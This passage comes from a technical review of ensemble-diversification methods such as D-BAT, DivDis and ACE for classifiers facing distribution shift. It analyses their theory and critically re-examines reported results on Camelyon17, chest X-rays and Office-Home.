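| 90% | over 99.9% | 3 |
| 70% | 95% | about 15 |
| 60% | 79% | about 65 |
| 52% | 56% | about 1,700 |

Hoeffding's bound gives higher label counts, 10 for the top row and about 3,700 for the bottom one, but the pattern is the same. Selection needs few labels only when one head is right almost everywhere the heads disagree, as happens when one head relies on the animal and the other on the background. If each head has learned a mixture of useful and misleading features, selecting with 15 labels is little better than chance.

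The choice between heads makes little difference in the bottom row. If the heads disagree on a fifth of the target, their accuracies differ by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 16 points in the top row. The developer therefore gains almost nothing by training two heads, even if they choose the right one.

These figures assume that the expert labels only disputed inputs. Suppose the heads disagree on 5% of the target and the better one is right on 90% of those inputs. If the expert labels randomly chosen inputs instead, a 96% chance of choosing the better head requires about 100 labels. The calculation also treats the labels as independent. The patches from Camelyon17's test hospital come from only ten slides, and 15 patches from one slide may share the same staining and cause a head to make the same mistake on all of them. With many classes, as in iWildCam, both heads can be wrong about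 a disputed photograph, and its label then doesn't help choose between them.

### Losses that fail to maximise disagreement

D-BAT's theorem takes for granted that training can maximise disagreement, but the agreement loss is only a smooth substitute for counting disagreements. In a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, Marchant and colleagues asked whether minimising such a substitute also maximises the true quantity, which they call disagreement discrepancy. In the form that corresponds to D-BAT, it is

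$$d = \alpha \, P_T(\text{new model contradicts old model}) \; - \; P_S(\text{new model contradicts labels})$$

where $P_T$ and $P_S$ are shares of the target and source inputs. A substitute is "Bayes consistent" if minimising it always maximises $d$, given unlimited data and a free choice of function.

Marchant and colleagues proved that two common substitutes are not consistent when there are more than two classes. One comes from Rosenfeld and Garg's work on bounding a model's error, the other from Ginsberg and colleagues' work on detecting harmful shifts. The failure concerns inputs that occur in both source and target. Let $r$ be an input's source density divided by $\alpha$ times its target density. If the old model labels the input correctly, contradicting the model there increases $d$ whenever $r$ is below 1.

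The loss of Ginsberg and colleagues encourages the new model to spread its probability evenly over all the other classes. Take a product review with five possible ratings and $r = 0.5$. At the minimum of the combined loss, the old rating has a probability of 0.33 and each of the other four has 0.17. The old rating is still the most likely, so the new model agrees with the old one where it should disagree. With $K$ classes, this happens for every $r$ between $1/(K-1)$ and 1. For Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, the range is narrower, from $K/(2K-2)$ to 1. When $K = 2$, both ranges are empty and both losses are consistent.

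The proof of inconsistency does not cover D-BAT's own loss. If D-BAT's first model is certain of its label, the agreement loss for two classes reduces to $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the second model's probability for that label. Marchant and colleagues propose this loss as a replacement, and it is consistent for two classes. If the first model is only 90% confident, the second starts to disagree when $r$ falls below 0.8 instead of 1, so some overlapping inputs are still treated wrongly.

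Marchant and colleagues state that their replacement is consistent for any number of classes, but with more than two it seems to need a further condition. The loss determines only the probability of the old label, not how the rest is divided among the other labels. In the five-ratings example, an even division again gives the old label 0.33 and each of the others 0.17, so a model can minimise the new loss and still predict the old label.

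The replacement still did better in experiments, finding a larger discrepancy than Rosenfeld and Garg's loss in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. In a test of shift detection on heart-disease records with five classes and ten target samples, it raised the area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.82 to 0.91. Neither experiment involved training diverse classifiers and selecting one, so the effect on target accuracy is unknown.

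The flaw is probably minor for domain shift. Images from a new hospital seldom look like source images, so $r$ is close to zero and all of these losses push towards disagreement. Subpopulation shift has far more overlap, but CivilComments, the purest example in WILDS, has only two classes.

### What several labelled domains can add

Several labelled source domains can also expose a spurious feature, which is the idea behind IRM. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, analysed when this is enough. In their model an input has $d$ dimensions. A stable part with $k$ dimensions determines the label $y$ through a linear rule plus noise, and the other $d-k$ dimensions are spurious. In domain $e$, the spurious part is

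$$x_{\text{sp}} = \mu_e \, y + \text{noise}$$

where all the noise is Gaussian and $\mu_e$ measures how strongly each spurious feature follows the label in that domain.

If $\mu_e$ is the same in every domain, comparing domains cannot identify the stable part, however much data there is. One example is a complete correlation that holds at every source hospital, where the missing information has to come from the target. If the differences between domains cover all $d-k$ spurious directions, the stable part is identifiable, apart from rare coincidences. This condition is demanding, because $E$ domains provide at most $E-1$ independent differences. In this model, Camelyon17's three training hospitals could expose at most two spurious directions, and iWildCam's 243 training cameras at most 242. Fewer domains are enough only if the spurious variation has some simpler structure.

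The amount of data needed in each domain also depends on how different the domains are. Zhou and colleagues derive a threshold

$$n^* \; \propto \; \frac{k(d-k)}{E \, \gamma^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the size of the largest difference between domains in the average value of a spurious feature, given the stable part. The formula assumes that the differences are substantial in every spurious direction. Well below the threshold, no method can recover the stable part reliably, and well above it the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Halving $\gamma$ quadruples the data requirement, so a few very different hospitals can be worth more than many similar ones. In simulations, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features that the method identified from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, ten times as much data increased it from 70% to 100%.

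Even enough data may not make the problem practical. Under an unproven assumption about the difficulty of a related search problem, Zhou and colleagues construct cases that an exhaustive search can solve but no efficient algorithm can. They also list four structures that make recovery easier:

- Only a few input features carry the stable signal.
- A matrix that compares the domains clearly separates stable from spurious directions.
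- Simple statistics, such as each feature's correlation with the label, vary between domains for spurious features and stay constant for stable ones.
- Stable and spurious features are uncorrelated within each domain.

Zhou and colleagues judge that Waterbirds, with its one strong background cue, roughly satisfies the condition on simple statistics. Subtler shifts that involve many features, like those in DomainBed, may not satisfy any of the last three conditions.

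## Controlled tests of unlabelled data, architecture and number of models

In experiments posted in December 2023, Benoit and colleagues examined how often training on real images produces a head that works on the target, which theory cannot settle. They changed the unlabelled data, the network and the number of models one at a time. They assumed oracle selection, so mistakes in choosing a head did not affect the comparison. To compare the two diversity losses alone, they also built a sequential version of DivDis that starts from the ERM model, as D-BAT does.

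### The spurious ratio of the unlabelled data

In symbols, with a true rule $h^*$ and a spurious rule $h_{sp}$, the spurious ratio of a dataset $D$ is

$$r_D = P_{x \sim D}\big[ h_{sp}(x) = h^*(x) \big]$$

It is 1 under a complete correlation and 0 where the spurious rule is always wrong.

The study's first proposition concerns points in a square. The true label is 1 in the right half, and the spurious rule gives 1 in the bottom half. Source points come only from the top-left and bottom-right quadrants, where the spurious rule matches the true label. Every model's decision boundary is a straight line through the centre, and the proposition assumes ERM has learned the spurious rule.

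At ratio 0, all the unlabelled points lie in the two disputed quadrants. D-BAT trains its second model to disagree with the spurious rule on all of them. Any boundary that runs through the source quadrants does this, but it also mislabels some source points unless it is exactly vertical. D-BAT therefore recovers the vertical boundary, which is the true rule. Sequential DivDis instead trains a model to agree with the spurious rule on half of the unlabelled points. The result is a diagonal boundary that cuts each disputed quadrant in two, so it classifies only half of the disputed points correctly.

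At ratio 0.5, the unlabelled points fill the whole square. The true rule now agrees with the spurious one on exactly half of these points, so sequential DivDis finds the true rule. If its models are fully confident, D-BAT returns the opposite of the spurious rule.

The error of sequential DivDis between these two values follows from simple counting. Suppose that the second model is right wherever the two rules agree, and still follows the spurious rule on a share $e$ of the disputed points. To agree with the first model on half of all unlabelled points, it needs

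$$r + (1-r)\,e = \tfrac12, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = \frac{1-2r}{2(1-r)}$$

At a ratio of 0.25, the model is wrong on a third of the disputed points. Above 0.5, the equation has no valid solution, because the undisputed points make up more than half of the data. The model can then reach independence only by contradicting labels that the source data already determine.

Benoit and colleagues tested the proposition on images that join a handwritten 0 or 1 to a car or a truck. In the source images, every 0 appeared with a car and every 1 with a truck. The vehicle was the true label, and the test images contained all four combinations equally. D-BAT did best with unlabelled images at ratio 0, and both versions of DivDis did best at 0.5. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points at other ratios and approached chance as the ratio neared 1. Tuning the diversity weight separately for each ratio, using labelled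 validation images, did not change the pattern.

The effect was much smaller on CelebA-CC, a set of celebrity portraits in which the label is hair colour and the source data contain only blond women and dark-haired men. The table gives average test accuracy.

| Method | Ratio 0 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6 | 82.8 | 74.6 |
| Sequential DivDis | 84.8 | 86.1 | 73.2 |

Each method again did best at its predicted ratio, but choosing wrongly between 0 and 0.5 lowered average accuracy by less than two points. Sequential DivDis matched D-BAT even at ratio 0. The large losses, of 10 to 13 points, occurred at ratio 1, where no unlabelled portrait broke the correlation. The averages may hide a larger change in the worst group, but the 30-point drop clearly comes from the digit-and-vehicle images and is not typical.

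*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to replicating the study, which it does not cite. The paper varied the ratio from 0 to 0.9 on six datasets, one of them text, and scored the heads on how well they recovered both the true and the spurious rule. DivDis again did best at a ratio of 0.5 and D-BAT at 0, and both got worse as the ratio moved away from those values.

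Daniels and colleagues also proved that the right ratio for DivDis is 0.5 only in special cases, such as when the labels are balanced. If the true rule gives label 1 to a share $p$ of the target and the spurious rule gives it to a share $q$, the two rules are independent when

$$r = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

If 90% of the target animals are cows and 90% of the backgrounds are grass, DivDis needs a ratio of 0.82. A developer who collected photographs with a ratio of 0.5 would be far below that.

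Another problem for D-BAT in these tests was its low typical accuracy at every ratio. Daniels and colleagues attribute this to the true and spurious features being about equally easy to learn in the datasets. ERM then uses a mixture of the two features, and training a second model to disagree with the first does not isolate either one. Their experiment on the standard Waterbirds data fits this explanation. D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 33.1%, below ERM's 51.1%, but it rose to 50.3% when they trained the first model on background labels. DivDis reached 67.7% without such labels.

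### Architecture and pretraining

Benoit and colleagues next held the data fixed and changed the network. They measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC, the completely correlated version of Waterbirds, and average accuracy on Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of object. For Office-Home, they used the same training and test styles as D-BAT's original experiment.

The table covers eight networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Five were trained without the labels, using the methods named in the first column. The other three were trained with the labels, and one of them was also trained to resist small adversarial changes to the images. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer. The D-BAT columns show the accuracy of D-BAT's second model, and the DivDis columns show the accuracy of the better DivDis head.

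| Pretrained network | Waterbirds-CC: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 7.0 | 22.6 | 20.4 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 23.1 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 9.2 | 15.4 | 22.5 | 43.9 | 46.1 | 39.6 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| ViT, MAE | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
| ViT, DINO | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 |
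| ResNet-50, labels, adversarial | 20.9 | 49.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 55.5 | 51.4 |
| ResNet-50, labels | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| ViT, labels | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |

ResNet-50 pretrained with labels performed best on Waterbirds-CC, and the ViT pretrained with labels performed best on Office-Home. The best network beat the second-best by 10 to 21 points, depending on the dataset and method.

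ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to which pretrained network to use. The MAE network had the highest ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning, but it trailed the best network by 12 to 32 points in these tests. DINO came third on ImageNet and failed almost completely with DivDis. Training settings may explain part of that failure, since ERM reached 55.5% on Office-Home from the same pretrained network and DivDis only 10.3%. The experiments used one optimiser and one learning rate for all networks.

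ERM is also sensitive to the choice of network. On Office-Home, its best network scored almost 15 points higher than its second best. On Waterbirds-CC, however, ERM scores were a poor guide to which network to diversify. MoCo-v2 had the best ERM score but gained almost nothing from D-BAT, while MAE started very low and gained more than 40 points.

Both methods did worse relative to ERM on Office-Home, the more realistic shift, than on Waterbirds-CC. Averaged over the eight networks, D-BAT's second model was 24 points more accurate than ERM on Waterbirds-CC and 2 points more accurate on Office-Home. The better DivDis head was 16 points more accurate than ERM on Waterbirds-CC but 8 points less accurate on Office-Home, where it fell below ERM for six of the eight networks. The ERM scores come from D-BAT's first model, so differences in training may account for some of the DivDis losses. Researchers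 built a single misleading feature into Waterbirds-CC, whereas the shift in Office-Home is a change of visual style, with no known misleading rule for the second model to avoid.

Pretraining seems to matter because it changes which rules a network tends to learn. On Waterbirds, the agreement score, which measures how well a labelling suits a network, was 0.84 for the true labels and 0.55 for random ones. Heads trained from scratch scored about 0.9, but their worst-group accuracy was only 25.3% with D-BAT and 28.9% with DivDis. With ImageNet pretraining, the agreement scores were similar, but worst-group accuracy rose to 59.1% and 81.3% respectively. The heads followed coherent rules in both cases, but without pretraining these were mostly the wrong rules.

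### More than two models

If neither of two models is good, the obvious remedy is to train more. Pagliardini and colleagues motivated D-BAT in this way, with a set of models that covers the whole space of solutions. Benoit and colleagues tested whether extra models could make up for a second-best network. The table shows the accuracy of the best model in each set.

| Dataset | Method and network | 2 models | 3 | 4 | 5 |
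|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | D-BAT, ViT with labels | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| Waterbirds-CC | DivDis, MoCo-v2 | 49.4 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 48.4 |
| Office-Home | D-BAT, MAE | 61.9 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Office-Home | DivDis, ResNet-50 with labels | 55.9 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 53.1 |

The largest gain was 2.3 points, well within the variation between runs, while the gaps to the best network were 10 to 21 points. D-BAT's figures cannot fall as models are added, because the oracle picks the best of all the models trained so far. But the later models themselves were worse on Waterbirds-CC, where the third, fourth and fifth each scored about 45%.

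DivDis performed worse when the number of heads rose to 64, probably because it averages its loss over pairs of heads. Sixty-four heads make 2,016 pairs, so two identical heads barely affect the average and training does little to separate them. Benoit and colleagues suggest penalising the worst pair instead, but they did not test this. The result is therefore stronger evidence against DivDis in its current form than against using a large set of models.

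Two models are also enough in principle for Waterbirds-CC, where the known candidate predictive features are the bird and the background. Teney and colleagues used collages with four predictive tiles, and a larger set of models found more of them. A real shift may involve many features, so the table does not establish that two models would be enough in that case.

Results at a larger scale are no more encouraging. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) trained sets of five models on ImageNet and used an oracle to choose the best for each test set. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet object classes, the best DivDis model scored 40.8% and the best model trained with D-BAT's loss scored 44.3%. A single ordinary model scored 44.7%, and the best of five ordinary models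 with different training settings scored 45.4%.

Rubinstein and colleagues also report that the choice of unlabelled data had little influence, which seems to conflict with the experiments on spurious ratios. But the diversity losses barely worked in their setting. On lightly corrupted ImageNet images, the five models gave an average of 1.04 different answers per image, fewer than the 1.11 from varying the training settings alone. The choice of unlabelled data cannot matter much if the models rarely disagree on it. Only the last two layers of each network were trainable, which may have limited the disagreement.

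### Unlabelled data that reverse the ranking of networks

The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. To show this, Benoit and colleagues divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, into two groups of five and used the group as the true label. They also used two artificial labellings of the same images. One was easier for an MLP (a simple fully connected network) to learn, and the other was easier for a ResNet-18. The source data were about 12,000 images on which both artificial labellings matched the true one, so under ERM each network learned the shortcut that was easier for it.

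They trained D-BAT with two versions of the unlabelled data. The table shows test accuracy, where chance is 50%.

| Unlabelled data | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP's shortcut always wrong, ResNet-18's right half the time | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| ResNet-18's shortcut always wrong, MLP's right half the time | 55.4 | 77.0 |

As the first proposition predicts, each network succeeded with the version that had a spurious ratio of 0 for its own shortcut and performed close to chance with the other. Accuracies changed roughly linearly as the researchers moved gradually from one version to the other. The ranking of a ViT and a ResNet-18 also reversed between versions, though by smaller margins. The ViT scored 76.4% and the ResNet-18 58.1% on one version, while the ViT scored 68.1% and the ResNet-18 79.0% on the other.

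The test images had the same distribution as the unlabelled ones, so changing the unlabelled data also changed the test. A fair comparison is therefore between networks on the same version. The researchers also designed the labellings adversarially, to exploit each network's inductive biases. The experiment shows that a reversal is possible, but not how often a new hospital or camera would cause one. It covers only D-BAT, because DivDis has no fixed first model to target.

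### Working without a known ratio

The spurious ratio depends on both the dataset and the particular shortcut. Measuring it requires target labels and knowledge of the shortcut, and a developer who had both would have less need for diversification. Benoit and colleagues suggest either estimating the ratio and mixing the two losses accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable ratio, but they tested neither approach.

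ACE, proposed by Daniels and colleagues, needs only a lower bound on how often the rules disagree in the target data. It trains two heads to disagree confidently on the inputs where they already disagree most, and does not train them to disagree on the rest. With the bound set at 50% of inputs, ACE beat DivDis and D-BAT whenever the rules disagreed that often, but did poorly when they disagreed less. With the bound at 10%, it was the best method at a true disagreement rate of 10% but lost accuracy as the rate rose.

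Daniels and colleagues set the bound without target labels by training ACE with many values and keeping the highest one that does not sharply worsen the validation loss. This loss combines errors on labelled source data with the disagreement term on unlabelled target data. The loss gave a very strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. However, they chose the cut-off for "sharply" knowing the true rate and the test results, so the procedure still needs a test on data where neither is known in advance. Two of the researchers work for Aligned AI, which partly funded the research, and a patent on the method is pending.

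Source labels alone may not be enough to tune these methods. Lee and colleagues concluded that they were enough for DivDis, but based this on the standard Waterbirds data, where some source photographs break the correlation between bird type and background. When the correlation was complete, Daniels and colleagues found almost no relation between source loss and test error for DivDis. The relation was strong for D-BAT, probably because source loss rises when the second model begins to contradict correct labels.

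A developer could instead try both methods on all eight pretrained networks and use target labels to choose the best result. Even if the better head from each of the 16 runs were already known, the developer would need about 285 randomly sampled target labels, by Hoeffding's bound, to find the best head with 95% confidence when it leads by 20 points, and about 1,140 when it leads by 10. *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024) might shorten the search. It trains a selector on many datasets with different shifts, and the selector ranks training algorithms for a new dataset from the dataset's characteristics, without training any models first. The selector is a proof of concept and ranks only algorithms, so the developer would still have to choose a pretrained network.

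Tissue slides from a new hospital may not have a single ratio to estimate. Stain, scanner and patient mix can each create a shortcut with its own ratio, and these ratios may vary within the target data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that widely used shift benchmarks mix quite different kinds of examples, including coherent subsets on which models with higher source accuracy do not have higher target accuracy. D-BAT's loss might therefore suit one part of the target data and DivDis's loss another.

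## Results when models are diversified on unlabelled target data

In the controlled tests, researchers could choose which unlabelled images DivDis and D-BAT received, but with real data the mix depends on the new setting. The two original papers report three tests closer to that situation: tissue slides from a new hospital, chest X-rays of untreated patients, and photographs of household objects after training on product pictures and clip art. The gain was large on the tissue slides and small on the other two, but it is unclear whether disagreement between models caused the large gain.

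### Scores on Camelyon17

Camelyon17 is the only one of the ten WILDS datasets that either paper used. On the test patches, which come from the fifth hospital, Lee and colleagues report 90.4% accuracy for DivDis, and Pagliardini and colleagues report 93.1% for D-BAT. The table compares these scores with those that Sagawa and colleagues obtained with ERM and with other methods that use unlabelled patches. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch train a network on its own predictions for unlabelled images and update those predictions with every batch. DANN penalises features that let a second classifier tell source from target images. Figures in brackets show variation between repeated runs.

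| Method | Accuracy at the fifth hospital | Source of unlabelled patches |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 (8.2) | fifth hospital |
| DANN | 68.4 (9.2) | fifth hospital |
| ERM, no augmentation | 70.8 (7.2) | none |
| FixMatch | 71.0 (4.9) | fifth hospital |
| CORAL | 77.9 (6.6) | fifth hospital |
| ERM, D-BAT's own baseline | 80.3 (0.4) | none |
| ERM, with augmentation | 82.0 (7.4) | none |
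| Noisy Student | 86.7 (1.7) | fifth hospital |
| D-BAT | 88.8 (1.4) | fourth hospital |
| DivDis | 90.4 (1.8) | fourth hospital |
| SwAV pre-training | 91.4 (2.0) | fifth hospital |
| D-BAT | 93.1 (0.3) | fifth hospital |

CORAL scores much higher here than the 59.5% in the original WILDS table because it is now trained with augmentation and unlabelled patches from the test hospital.

Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with only five of these methods: Pseudo-Label, DANN, FixMatch, CORAL and Noisy Student. All but Noisy Student did worse than ERM with augmentation, so those four are easy to beat. Their table omits both ERM and SwAV. SwAV, which comes from the same set of results, scored a point higher than DivDis, a difference within the variation between runs. SwAV has no disagreement term, so a score of about 90% on this dataset is not in itself evidence that diversification works.

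DivDis beats ERM by 20 points when compared with the 70.3% in the original WILDS table, and by 8 points when ERM is trained with augmentation. Neither paper tested group-robust training on Camelyon17. The only available figure is Koh and colleagues' 68.4% for Group DRO, which was trained without augmentation or unlabelled patches.

The D-BAT result is easier to interpret because Pagliardini and colleagues trained their own ERM models on the same network. D-BAT beat those models by 12.8 points, reaching 93.1%, with unlabelled patches from the test hospital, and by 8.5 points with patches from the fourth hospital. The 93.1% is close to the 93.2% that Koh and colleagues' ERM scored on held-out patches from its training hospitals, so the usual loss from moving to a new hospital almost disappeared.

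The accuracy of D-BAT's ERM baseline varied by only 0.4 points across three runs, compared with about 7 points in the WILDS experiments. If single runs varied by 7 points, three would land this close together only about 0.3% of the time. The reported model is the better of two on validation data, which reduces the variation somewhat, but the training set-up probably differed in other ways too.

The method from *Predicting is not Understanding*, which diversifies input gradients, scored 82.5%, level with augmented ERM, although its score comes from oracle selection.

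### What each method had to work with

The methods differ in their networks, their images and their labels. The table compares the two diversification papers with the WILDS baselines.

| | DivDis | D-BAT | WILDS baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | not stated | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121, the WILDS default |
| Augmentation | not stated | not stated | random image changes, including colour, and masked squares; one ERM row has none |
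| Unlabelled patches | fourth hospital | fifth hospital, or fourth in a separate test | fifth hospital (none for ERM) |
| Labels from outside the source | 16 by default; hospital not stated | validation labels from the fourth hospital | validation labels from the fourth hospital |
| Selection rule | head with the highest accuracy on the queried labels | model with the higher validation accuracy | settings and stopping point with the best validation score |
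| ERM baseline | none | 80.3% | 70.8% without augmentation, 82.0% with |

DivDis's unlabelled patches came from the fourth hospital, not from the test hospital. Lee and colleagues describe them as target data, and the number they give, 600,030, fits either hospital, but they say they used the official validation set. The baselines in their comparison had patches from the test hospital. DivDis was at a disadvantage in this respect, so matching SwAV is more impressive than it looks from the scores alone. When D-BAT also used the fourth hospital's patches, it scored 88.8%, compared with 90.4% for DivDis, a difference within the variation between runs.

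Where DivDis got its query labels is less clear. The method normally asks an expert to label the 16 unlabelled inputs on which the heads differ most. Here those inputs are patches that Sagawa and colleagues cut from slides no pathologist had annotated, so they have no labels. The labels must have come from other patches, either from the fourth hospital, which the WILDS rules allow, or from the fifth, which would make them test labels. Using 16 test labels to choose between two heads would give only a small advantage, but the result would no longer follow the standard protocol.

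The paper also gives the number of labelled source patches as 455,954, which is the total for all five hospitals, including the test patches. The training set has 302,436 patches, so this is probably a mistake in the description and not a sign that DivDis trained on the test data.

The default settings of DivDis don't suit the mix of labels in the unlabelled patches. Half of the labelled patches contain tumour, but Sagawa and colleagues drew the unlabelled ones at random from whole slides and expect about 95% to be tumour-free. By default, DivDis includes a loss term that pushes each head to predict labels in the same proportions as in the source. A head that matched those proportions would label half of the unlabelled patches as tumour, ten times too many, and would be wrong on at least 45% of them. DivDis still did well at the fifth hospital, so either this term had little influence or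 it used different proportions. Lee and colleagues list the weights of the diversity terms for their other experiments but not for Camelyon17.

It is also unclear how diverse the two heads were. If one head labels every patch correctly, a head whose predictions are statistically independent of it can do no better than chance, because its predictions carry no information about the label. If DivDis had achieved both its aims, it would therefore have produced one good head and one useless one at the fourth hospital. If both heads were good, the diversity term had not separated them much, and something else must explain the high score. The rejected head's accuracy would help to distinguish these cases, but the paper reports only the selected head's accuracy.

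### D-BAT's disagreement weight of one millionth

The evidence that the disagreement term was weak is more direct for D-BAT. Pagliardini and colleagues tried six values of the term's weight α on Camelyon17, from 0.1 down to 0.000001, and the smallest gave the highest validation accuracy.

A short calculation gives the largest effect that such a penalty can have on a single prediction. Let $q$ be the first model's probability of tumour for an unlabelled patch, and $p$ the second model's. The second model computes $p$ from a score called a logit, $z$, through the formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The agreement loss is

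$$A = -\log\big( q(1-p) + (1-q)p \big)$$

and its slope with respect to the logit is

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial z} = \frac{(2q-1)\,p(1-p)}{q(1-p) + (1-q)p}$$

Suppose that $q$ is at least 1/2. Dropping the term $(1-q)p$ from the denominator can only make the fraction larger, so the slope is at most $(2q-1)p/q$. Since $2q-1$ is never greater than $q$, this is at most $p$. When $q$ is below 1/2, the same argument with the classes swapped shows that the size of the slope is at most $1-p$. The slope is therefore always smaller than 1 in size, and the weighted penalty obeys

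$$\alpha \left| \frac{\partial A}{\partial z} \right| < \alpha = 0.000001$$

The agreement loss itself can grow without limit when both models are certain of the same label, but its push on the logit cannot.

The ordinary training loss has a much larger gradient than the penalty. For a labelled patch, its gradient has size one minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. A patch classified correctly with 99.9% confidence still produces a gradient of 0.001, a thousand times the largest that the penalty can produce on an unlabelled patch. The training gradient falls to the penalty's maximum only at 99.9999% confidence.

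This bound depends on how the penalty is scaled. The paper's formula divides both sums by the number of labelled examples, and there are about twice as many unlabelled patches as labelled ones, so the effective weight could be two millionths. The algorithm instead draws one labelled and one unlabelled input at a time and multiplies the penalty by α alone. An implementation that summed the penalty over a batch of 128 unlabelled patches while averaging the source loss would raise the weight to about 0.00013, but neither the formula nor the algorithm describes such a sum.

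Small pushes can add up over a long training run. Pagliardini and colleagues trained for 60 epochs, or passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a momentum of 0.9, which multiplies the effect of a steady push by ten. The paper does not give the batch size. With batches of 32, there would be about 567,000 steps, and the penalty could shift the constant term in the network's output by at most

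$$567{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 10 \times 0.000001 \approx 0.006$$

A shift of that size changes a probability of 50% to 50.15%. But each logit depends on millions of other weights, and small changes to many of them could have a larger combined effect. It is therefore doubtful, but still possible, that the penalty caused the gain.

Pagliardini and colleagues say a small weight on disagreement worked best partly because a large network can disagree easily, and partly because tissue from the new hospital resembles the training data. The first model is therefore already right about most of it, and strong disagreement would force the second model to make errors. The scores support this explanation. If the first model is as accurate as the ERM baseline, a second model that always contradicted it would score 19.7%, and one with 93.1% accuracy must agree with it on at least 73% of the test patches.

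These reasons explain why large weights do harm, but not why a weight of nearly zero adds almost 13 points. One millionth was the smallest value tried in the search, so a smaller weight, or none, might have done equally well.

Chance is unlikely to explain the high D-BAT scores. A tiny change can alter how a large network trains, but on average it should have the same effect as a new random seed. ERM models with different seeds averaged 80.3%, while the D-BAT scores were much higher and varied by only 0.3 points over three runs.

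The unlabelled patches could have had an effect without any disagreement. ResNet-50's batch-normalisation layers rescale internal features by their mean and variance in the current batch, and during training they also store running averages of these statistics for later use. If the unlabelled patches pass through the second model in training mode, those averages move towards the new hospital's staining, even when α is zero. The ERM models train without the unlabelled patches, so they would not benefit in this way. This is a hypothesis, since the paper does not describe how these layers were handled. The larger gain from the test hospital's own patches is consistent with it, but also with a real benefit from disagreement.

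Two more training runs could distinguish between the explanations. One would set α to zero but still pass the unlabelled patches through the network. The other would keep α at one millionth but take the stored averages from source patches only. If accuracy reached about 93% in the first run and stayed near 80% in the second, the disagreement penalty would not be responsible for the improvement.

The ensemble scores show only that the second model was better than the first. The average of the two models scored 91.9% when they were diversified on the test hospital's patches and 85.9% when they were diversified on the fourth hospital's, both lower than the selected model alone. An average of two ordinary ERM models scored 80.9%.

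### Chest X-rays with and without a drain

Researchers have identified no single misleading feature in Camelyon17. In CXR-14, a large public collection of chest X-rays, the misleading feature is the treatment drain visible in many images of a collapsed lung. Lee and colleagues did not add the drains to the images, so the dataset is a natural test of whether diversification can separate a shortcut from the disease.

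DivDis had two heads, with both diversity weights set to 10, and 16 labels were used to choose between them. Pseudo-Label was also run to measure how much the unlabelled images contributed by themselves. The main measure is AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a collapsed lung than to a randomly chosen patient without one. The last two columns split the patients with a collapsed lung by whether a drain is visible.

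| Method | Accuracy | AUC, all patients | AUC, drain visible | AUC, no drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.3% | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.717 |
| Pseudo-Label | 89.8% | 0.835 | 0.904 | 0.721 |
| DivDis | 93.4% | 0.836 | 0.902 | 0.737 |

The patients without a drain matter most, since doctors have already diagnosed and treated the others. For them, DivDis improved the AUC from ERM's 0.717 to 0.737. This means that out of every hundred pairs of one patient with the condition and one without, it ranks two more correctly. Pseudo-Label gained only 0.004, so most of the improvement did not come from the unlabelled images alone. DivDis's gain is small but probably real, since the variation between runs was only 0.005 for ERM and 0.001 for DivDis.

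Over all patients, DivDis scored 0.001 above Pseudo-Label, much less than the variation between runs. Its accuracy rose by more, but accuracy depends on the threshold between "disease" and "no disease", and a better threshold can raise accuracy without improving how well the model ranks patients.

The chosen head still appears to rely on drains. ERM's AUC is 0.187 higher for patients with a drain than for those without. With DivDis, the difference is 0.165, about an eighth smaller. If the head had stopped using drains altogether, its AUC for patients with drains would probably be noticeably lower than ERM's, but it is only 0.002 lower. Some difference between the two groups might remain even for a model that ignored drains, because the patients may differ in other ways, such as disease severity.

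The experiment also gave DivDis a favourable set of unlabelled images, because Lee and colleagues chose validation X-rays so that half showed a drain. The diversity step did not require diagnoses for these images, but selecting them required knowing which ones contained drains. A hospital that collected its recent X-rays without this selection would get whatever proportion its patients had. Group-robust training would be a natural alternative for a developer who could also annotate drains in the training images, but the paper did not test it on this dataset.

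### Office-Home

Office-Home involves a larger change in appearance, from product pictures and clip art to ordinary photographs. Pagliardini and colleagues used ResNet-18, a smaller network, and the best value of α was 0.00001. The table gives average accuracy over six runs.

| Unlabelled images | ERM, one model | D-BAT, one model | ERM, two-model ensemble | D-BAT, two-model ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
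| Photographs | 50.4 | 51.1 | 52.0 | 52.7 |
| Artworks | 51.7 | 51.7 | 53.9 | 54.5 |

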